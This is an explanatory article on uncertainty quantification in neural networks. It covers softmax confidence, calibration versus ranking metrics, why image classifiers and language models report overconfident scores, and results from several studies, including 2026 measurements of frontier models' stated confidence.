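# Model-reported and objective uncertainty: deciding whether a neural network is certain

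## What it means to call a network certain

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the program reproduces the known answers to a collection of examples. People then run it on cases whose answers they do not know, and some of its answers will be wrong. Most networks that sort inputs into classes also produce a number with each answer that looks like the probability that the answer is right. Many systems use that number to decide whether to act or to hand the case to a person. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies where such numbers come from, how well they match the networks' errors, and what can replace them when the match is poor.

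Suppose a neural network in a car reads a traffic sign as "speed limit 80" when the sign shows 30. If the car acts on that answer, it will drive far too fast. It could instead disregard the reading, hold a cautious speed and wait for a better image. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) covers this task and describes a common safeguard: a monitor runs alongside the network, and the system overrides the answer or takes another countermeasure when uncertainty is high. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate.

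### From raw scores to "certain"

A classifier computes one raw score for each class it knows. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the logits for "limit 80", "limit 30" and "stop" are 6, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total gives 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The network answers "limit 80", and its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the softmax value of the predicted class, is 0.947. Adding ten to all three logits would change nothing. Only the gaps between scores count, above all the margin between the two largest, which here is 3.

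The softmax calculation does not compare the network's answer with the truth. Its probabilities must sum to one over the classes the network was trained on, so a traffic-sign network shown a photograph of a bakery sign still divides the full 100% among traffic signs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%.

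A designer turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold and treating every answer at or above it as certain. *How to teach an AI to question itself*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of calling an answer certain when its uncertainty is below 20%, or its confidence above 80%. The stop-sign detectors in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) discard a detection only when its probability falls below 0.20. Because thresholds differ this much, saying that a network was certain means little without giving the threshold. Choosing a good one requires cases labelled with the right answers.

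### Four outcomes and two rates

Once a threshold is set, each answer is either certain or uncertain and either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) uses these to define two measures. The remaining error rate is the share of all answers that are certain but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that are certain and right.

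Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, and the threshold marks 800 of its answers as certain, 20 of them wrong.

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The remaining error rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the remaining accuracy rate is 780/1,000, or 78%. The threshold reduces the number of wrong answers the system acts on from 100 to 20, but it also sends 120 right answers to the fallback.

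Dividing the 20 errors by the 800 certain answers gives a different figure, 2.5%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this the selective risk, and they call the remaining error rate the generalized risk. In their view, the selective risk is the right figure to give a patient whose prediction has already passed the threshold, while the generalized risk describes the whole system, including cases it has yet to accept or reject. The two can move in opposite directions. If a stricter threshold left only 100 certain answers, 5 of them wrong, the generalized risk would fall to 0.5%, but the selective risk would double to 5% and the remaining accuracy rate would drop to 9.5%.

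*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains why the certain but wrong cell gets so much attention. If a vehicle can slow down and stop whenever its perception is uncertain, only a certain and wrong answer puts it in danger. A network that is never certain has a remaining error rate of zero, but the car never leaves its fallback mode, so the remaining error rate means little without the remaining accuracy rate. The argument also assumes that the fallback is safe, which is plausible for a slow shuttle on a private road but much less so for a car that brakes on a motorway at every doubtful sign.

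### The network's report and the chance that it is wrong

Model-reported confidence is easy to confuse with objective uncertainty. The first is the figure the network itself gives, whether an MSP or, for a language model, a percentage in words. The second is the probability that the answer is wrong, estimated from evidence other than that figure. In the sign example, the network reported 0.947, but we don't yet know how often it is right when it reports such a figure.

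Groß and colleagues define uncertainty as the probability of a specific failure, so its value depends on what counts as a failure and which population of cases is considered. They count any answer that differs from the traffic sign's actual class. An engineer who counted only misreadings that raise the speed limit would get a lower figure from the same network. Their population is the cases a roadworthy passenger car would encounter while driving in Germany at various times and in varied weather. To build test data, they took benchmark images of German signs and added combinations of nine defects, including rain, haze, darkness and dirt on the lens. They drew these combinations from 2.7 million realistic settings based on weather records and street maps.

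An error rate from such data is objective in the sense that it is a frequency relative to that population. Anyone who uses the same definition of failure, population and labelled cases will compute the same number, and more labelled cases will reduce the sampling error. (Twenty errors in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%.) But the figure is specific to its population, and an error rate for Germany may be quite wrong for Norway. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term distribution shift for a change in real-world situations compared with the training set, and warn that such changes can alter a network's performance significantly. A measured error rate can likewise become inaccurate when conditions drift away from those of the test data.

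The frequency's meaning is less clear for a single image. A network might have an error rate of 2% over all driving, 5% in rain, and 12% in rain with a dirty lens. All three are correct frequencies for a picture taken in the rain through a dirty lens. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem, that one event belongs to many classes and each gives it a different probability. More data does not necessarily resolve this. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that two models can fit the observed frequencies equally well across many classes and still disagree sharply about many individual cases.

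*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats this as no real problem, since one can choose a prediction method whose probabilities match the frequencies on the sets of cases one cares about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a match within groups guarantees a common meaning for equal scores only if someone already knows the right group for each individual. That objection is strong for a person facing a single consequential score, but much weaker for an operator using a threshold to sort thousands of images a day, who bears the errors in bulk and needs to know their frequency. People still have to choose the population, and an honest report of an error rate states which one they chose.

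### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways.

The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the strict version: among all answers in a dataset with confidence c, the fraction that are right is exactly c. Of the answers at 80%, then, 80% are right. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses, calibration is a property of a set of answers, and no one can check it on a single one. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and weights each gap by the bin's share of all N cases:

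ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) · |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

Suppose the 800 certain answers in the table above have an average confidence of 0.99 and the 200 uncertain ones 0.70. Their accuracies are 0.975 and 0.60, respectively. With those two groups as bins, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.032.

The other virtue is ranking, meaning right answers should score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scores are. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the only scores in the table were "certain" and "uncertain", the AUROC would be 0.83.

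A network can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible, as two invented networks show. Both are right on 900 of 1,000 cases. Network A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Its ECE is zero because 90% of its answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its answers have the same score, so no threshold can separate the errors. Valdenegro-Toro lists this kind of constant confidence as a degenerate case of calibration. Network B gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. As a probability, 0.98 is absurd for answers that are always wrong, and the ECE is 0.107 with each score in its own bin. Yet the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 separates every error from the right answers.

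*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a system which only has to accept or reject cases needs scores that rank the cases well, but they don't have to be calibrated. Its designer can set the cut-off on labelled data, for instance so that 20% of cases go to the fallback, without reading the score as a probability. Calibration matters when someone does read it that way, such as a doctor weighing a 10% chance of error against the cost of another test.

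One of the two defects is also easier to repair. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if confidence ranks cases correctly by probability, some monotonic (order-preserving) function will convert it into the correct probabilities. One can estimate that function from labelled data. This remedy doesn't work for network A, because no function can turn one constant into two different numbers.

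Real scores usually fall between the two extremes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network that was wrong on about 5% of test images. Its wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%, which is far too high as a probability of being correct, yet the AUROC was 0.93. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined 23,391 candidate answers from AI agents that deliberate in groups. Stated confidence averaged 0.790 and accuracy was 0.518, with an ECE of 0.278 and an AUROC of 0.721. A monotonic correction, which rescales the scores but cannot add distinctions they lack, brought the ECE below 0.05 on held-out answers. After the correction, only 14% of the answers had a confidence of 0.7 or more, and 91% of those were right.

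The AUROC does not account for how many errors the network makes. Jaeger and colleagues describe how a method that changes the network's training can add new errors that are easy to spot, which improves the AUROC while making the network worse. The remaining error and accuracy rates reveal this because both count all cases.

### Where evidence about an error can come from

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, such as a sign too blurred for anyone to read. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as when a sign hardly appears in the training set. More training examples can reduce model uncertainty but do not remove data uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type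 depending on the model and the features it uses. A misread sign has the same consequences for a car whichever type of uncertainty caused it.

More useful for deciding whether to believe a network is how far the evidence stands apart from it. From least to most independent, the options are:

1. The network's raw output, such as the MSP. It costs nothing extra, but it comes out of the same computation as the answer, so whatever produced the wrong class may also have produced the high score.
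2. That output after a correction with labelled cases. The scale now rests on outside evidence, while the order of the cases still comes from the network.
3. The network's behaviour under perturbation. One changes the image slightly, or switches off random parts of the network, and sees whether the answer holds. This reveals fragile answers, though a network can also be wrong quite stably.
4. Other networks trained on the same task. Their disagreement is a warning, but networks that learned from the same data can share a mistake.
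5. A separate model that uses only outside conditions and labelled outcomes. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call this outside-model estimation, as opposed to in-model estimation. It treats the network as a black box and estimates its error rate from factors such as rain or the distance to a pedestrian.

A more independent uncertainty estimate is not necessarily better at detecting errors. A model whose only inputs are the rain, the lens and the distance gives the same estimate for every image taken under the same conditions, so it cannot be used to identify which of two such images the network got wrong. The network's own score might separate them, and the plain softmax score did best overall in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

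Labels are still needed even if the networks are independent. If nine networks out of ten agree on "limit 80", the answer is not necessarily 90% likely to be right. Estimating that probability requires labels from the roads where the car will drive, to count how often answers with nine-out-of-ten agreement were right.

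## Why a classifier's confidence runs too high

The misread speed limit sign had an MSP of 0.947 because its top logit was 3 higher than the next one. Training, not the softmax function, determines the size of that gap, and the usual training method tends to make it large.

### Margins grow after the answers are right

Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For one training case, this is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes and a margin m in favour of the correct one,

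p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)  and  loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. A margin of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.049, and a margin of 6 gives 0.998 and 0.0025. The answer is right all three times, but the loss keeps falling and would reach zero only at an infinite margin. An algorithm that works by reducing the loss therefore keeps widening the margins of examples the network already gets right.

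Multiplying every logit by the same factor, for instance by enlarging the last layer's weights, is an easy way to widen all the gaps between logits at once. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) shows that this raises the softmax score without changing the predicted class. It lowers the loss on training cases the network classifies correctly and raises it on those it gets wrong. While the network still makes training errors, the two effects balance. If 10% of a group of very similar training images have a different label from the rest, the loss on that group is lowest when the network gives the majority label its correct probability of 90%.

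A large network can get nearly every training case right. After that, little limits the scale of its logits except regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Confidence near 100% then matches the network's accuracy on the training set, but the larger scale also raises its confidence on new images, where its accuracy is lower. For example, a wrong answer with a margin of 1 has a confidence of 0.73, which rises to 0.95 if training triples all the logits. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* tracked the size of the logits during training and found that they grew for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

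Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the result on networks that were then state of the art. They compared LeNet, an old five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. These are some of their calibration errors, before any correction:

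| Data | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.104 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 |
| 20 News (news articles) | Text network, 3 layers | 0.080 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 |

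The house-number network was wrong only about 2% of the time, so a confidence near 1 was nearly correct.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. ECE rose with depth, with width, and with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they don't claim to have shown causation. Their most telling evidence is a training curve from CIFAR-100. Over one stretch of training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on the same images rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

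A network can have wide margins without being overconfident. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that the calibration gap widens only where confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy. Where a network was underconfident, wider margins close the gap. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median MSP above 0.99999 and a median margin of 14.4 for a CIFAR-10 network, and calls such networks overconfident. But the network usually gets the median case right, so near-certainty about it is reasonable. Judging overconfidence requires knowing how confident the network is when it is wrong.

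### Current image models

The 2017 finding no longer holds for image classifiers in general. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest models then were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (small pattern detectors applied across the whole image).

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, but its confidence was too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE of 0.038).

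Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Their candidates include the architecture, very large pre-training datasets and heavier regularization. Regularization could contribute through label smoothing, for example, which is a common form that sets the training target for the correct class a little below 1. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, and any wider margin raises it. This has much the same effect as the mislabelled 10% in the earlier example, except that it is deliberate.

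Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so underconfidence gave the three newer models some protection. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected by the original method, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because the shift cancelled part of their underconfidence. The ECE of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This protection did not extend to photographs of skin lesions. Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on such photographs and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose along with classification error for every design. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pre-training on similar pictures, not from the architecture.

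Two papers from August 2026 also suggest that pre-training affects calibration. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, Huang and Razavian (2026) compared vision transformers of the same size that had been pre-trained in different ways. They kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained only a new final layer for each task, using retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The model pre-trained on labelled ImageNet categories was generally worse calibrated than those pre-trained without labels, even though the medical tasks had little to do with those categories.

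Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial scenes, again with fixed weights and a new final layer. On two of the datasets, where every network received the same colour images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) on clean scenes was about 0.02. Under simulated cloud, it rose to 0.25 for general-purpose networks and 0.44 for those pre-trained on satellite or aerial imagery. A low calibration error on clean images is therefore weak evidence that the error will be low on cloudy ones, even for a network whose pre-training seems suited to the task.

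### No output for "none of these"

Softmax can represent uncertainty between known classes. For a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, it can return about 0.5 for each. But it has no way to indicate that an image belongs to none of the known classes, as when a traffic-sign network is shown a bakery sign.

This causes trouble more often with some unfamiliar images than with others. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. The network's average MSP was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. The average for house numbers is lower, but it is still right at the 80% threshold in Fraunhofer's example.

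A designer can try to train the network to be less confident about images outside its classes. Hein and colleagues trained another version to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, including noise that an algorithm had altered to raise the network's confidence. The average MSP on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the average MSP was 0.76 with or without the extra training. This training seems to help least with images that resemble the training set, which are also the easiest to mistake for a known class.

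### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The family includes most networks built from ReLUs, which are units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

The proof rests on a simple picture. For any given input, some of the ReLUs are on (passing a positive number) and the others are off. As long as that pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network reduces to a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

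f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, and V has one row per class. Each pattern holds in one region of input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight ray. Once the ray leaves a convex region, it cannot re-enter it, and since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on V and a are fixed, and the logits are

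f(αx) = α·Vx + a

The gaps between the logits now grow in proportion to α, apart from a constant. Suppose the constant is zero and the logits at some point on the ray are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the top probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Five times farther out, the logits are 10, 5 and 0, and the top probability is 0.99. The margin between the top two logits has grown from 1 to 5, even though the input may look no more like the predicted class than before.

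The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, as in the formula above. ReLU layers, convolutions and the usual pooling operations all qualify.
- No two rows of V may be identical in the outer region, because two classes with the same row could tie forever. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network.
- The result covers almost every direction, leaving out the rare ones in which the top two classes tie.
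- Inputs must be free to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

The last condition is the weak point in practice. Hein and colleagues tested it by scaling up random noise images until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which in most cases puts pixels outside the valid range. When they forced the pixels back into that range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. So the construction can produce valid images that get unwarranted high confidence, though a camera is unlikely to produce such images.

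Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't remove the effect, since a larger α offsets the division. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near the training points. Far from the data, radial basis function networks provably give all classes nearly equal probability. Gillis and Trappenberg list a later remedy for ReLU networks, a 2020 method that treats the last layer's weights as uncertain.

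Attackers can also make a classifier's confidence misleading. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can alter inputs so that wrong answers get more confidence than right ones, without changing any predicted class.

### Why unfamiliar images often get low confidence anyway

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) starts from the observation that softmax confidence is useful for spotting unfamiliar images, which it would not be if ReLU networks were always this confident away from their training data. Softmax confidence achieves an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the network and the data. The AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Methods designed to do better typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

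Their explanation concerns the last layer. By that point, the network has turned the image into a list of numbers, its features, which can be written as a vector z. Each class k has a weight vector wₖ, and leaving aside a small constant, its logit is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between z and wₖ. High confidence usually takes a long feature vector that points close to the weight vector of one class. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why unfamiliar images tend to lack this.

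The arrangement of the weight vectors in the last layer can help a classifier give unfamiliar images low confidence. In trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and spread out about evenly, which for three classes means roughly 120 degrees apart. That leaves wide low-confidence zones between the classes, where unfamiliar images can land. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three handwritten digits, fixing the last layer in advance in some of them, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. Every version classified more than 99% of the digits correctly. The AUROC for telling digits from clothing was 0.989 with evenly spread vectors and 0.986 with a last layer that trained normally, but only 0.70 to 0.74 with three poorer arrangements. The evenly spread arrangement also gave a lower cross-entropy than the poorer ones,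 so ordinary training tends towards it even though it doesn't optimize for good uncertainty estimates.

The other reason is that the layers learn to detect the patterns that separate the known classes and to filter out the rest. An unfamiliar image contains few of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector is usually shorter or points between classes. Shortening a vector along its ray shrinks the logits. For example, at a fifth of the length, logits of 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.99 to 0.67.

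Pearce and colleagues looked for this effect across a whole input space by shrinking handwritten digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. They then fed a trained network more than 100 million random patterns and picked out the ones it classified most confidently as each digit. These patterns were noisy, but all had features that resembled the digit.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations of runaway confidence are misleading. With only two input numbers, there are hardly any features to extract, and the most obvious way to create an outlier is to multiply a training point by a large number. Few unfamiliar images arise that way. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits might be shown a photograph of a shoe, which can't be produced by brightening a digit.

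### The failures that remain

Pearce and colleagues then asked why the softmax AUROC falls short of a perfect 1. They trained a ResNet on each of five image sets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. For comparison, they fitted a density model to the features of the training images to measure how unusual a new image's features are. They attribute a miss to the softmax layer when the density model detects an unfamiliar image and softmax does not. In these cases, the features are unusual but lie in a region where confidence is high. They call this extrapolation, and it is the closest match to the failure in Hein's theorem. They attribute the misses that the density model shares to feature overlap, where the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images nearly the same features.

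| Trained on | Softmax AUROC | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

On average, feature overlap causes more of the loss than extrapolation does. Overlap causes most of it on the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation causes most of it on the two simple greyscale sets. This division assumes that the density model is good. If the model misses images whose features really are unusual, part of the loss in the last column is actually due to extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues spent considerable effort tuning the model, but they cannot rule this out.

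Pre-training removed nearly all of the loss. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on sets such as satellite images, pets or flowers averaged an AUROC of 0.995. This test was easy because the sets look very different from one another, as satellite images do from cats. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets and that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds. They did not study calibration or deliberate attacks.

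Their reply to the far-away argument is therefore convincing for images unrelated to the task, but many operational errors occur on images that are related to it. A speed limit sign in heavy rain, for example, belongs to a known class and shares most of its features with signs in the training set. The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues is closer to this situation. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet confidence stayed so high that a confidence filter let almost every answer through. The networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial imagery became the most overconfident. Cloud changed their features less than it changed those of the general-purpose networks, but the features lost just as much of the information needed for the task. This looks like feature overlap in practice. If a clouded scene has nearly the same features as a clear one, a score computed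 from those features is unlikely to reveal the cloud.

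## Why a language model's stated confidence runs too high

An image classifier's confidence comes from a single set of class probabilities, but a language model can produce at least three confidence figures for the same answer, and they often disagree. The figure most people see is the percentage the model writes when asked, and it can be far above the model's accuracy.

### Three figures for one answer

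A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as in a classifier.

The token probability is the softmax probability of the tokens that make up the answer. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.55 on a multiple-choice question and then answers B, the token probability is 0.55. For an answer several tokens long, it is the product of the tokens' probabilities. This product also falls when the model splits probability between two wordings of the same fact, whether or not the fact is right.

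Self-rated truth, usually written P(True), is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "probably". Users can get it even from closed models, where they often cannot see token probabilities.

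A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. When it writes "90%", it samples the token "90" from its next-token probabilities, and that number doesn't have to match the 0.55 it gave to B. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training text teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right. Training could still create a link between the two numbers, since the same network computes both and the answer is often already in the text when the model writes its confidence. Only experiments can show how strong that link is.

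### Small open models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured stated confidence and token probability on the same answers. Their main results cover five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability.

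| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the token figures after rescaling the probabilities of the valid answer letters to sum to one. They report that this rescaling shifts the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average, which is smaller than the gaps in the table, from 0.29 to 0.58.

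On four easier benchmarks, the gap was usually near zero or negative, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability. One would expect this if the models gave similarly high numbers for every task, since a high number is about right when the questions are easy. The gap also varies with language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal.

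Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes, and the model should be certain where it is only if the clues rule out two of them. In the uncertain stories, the model wrote "is" instead of "might" 14% of the time, and it failed to answer "I don't know" in 27% of the cases where that was correct. When the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, it gave the maximum 80% of the time, even though a 4 would have counted as uncertain. They tested only this model and switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which other studies have found to reduce overconfidence.

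Models trained to reason at length also tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a set of maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Most gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

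These high values can still rank answers to some extent. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 across eight maths benchmarks. The smaller Gemma 3 4B did much worse on trivia questions in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), where it stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the network's output contained information that the stated number left out.

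### Frontier models in 2026

Results on models this small may not hold for the largest ones, whose developers publish little on the subject. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major releases since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4's report included calibration curves, but none of the later ones gave any calibration metric. Outside testers provide some of the missing measurements. Scale AI, for example, uses models' stated confidence to compute their calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

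Three studies tested frontier models between July and September 2026:

- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each.
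- Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers to the age and gender of their writers.

The document figures below are for the condition in which the models received only the files they needed.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
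| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Matching writers | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Matching writers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| Matching writers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Matching writers | Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Matching writers | DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

A model can be well calibrated on average on one task and not on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was almost exactly right for the writers and about 16 points too high for the documents. Claude Fable 5's was 27 points too low for the writers and slightly too high for the documents.

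The conjectures show the largest gap, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose them itself, listing problems it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Choosing problems this way favours those on which the model is overconfident, so the gap might be smaller on a list someone else drew up. The model's estimates still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714, though this figure is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems. It solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

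On the documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, so a confidence threshold can do little to separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The automatic grader exaggerated the problem somewhat because it rejected some correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez mixed the needed files with irrelevant ones, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50%.

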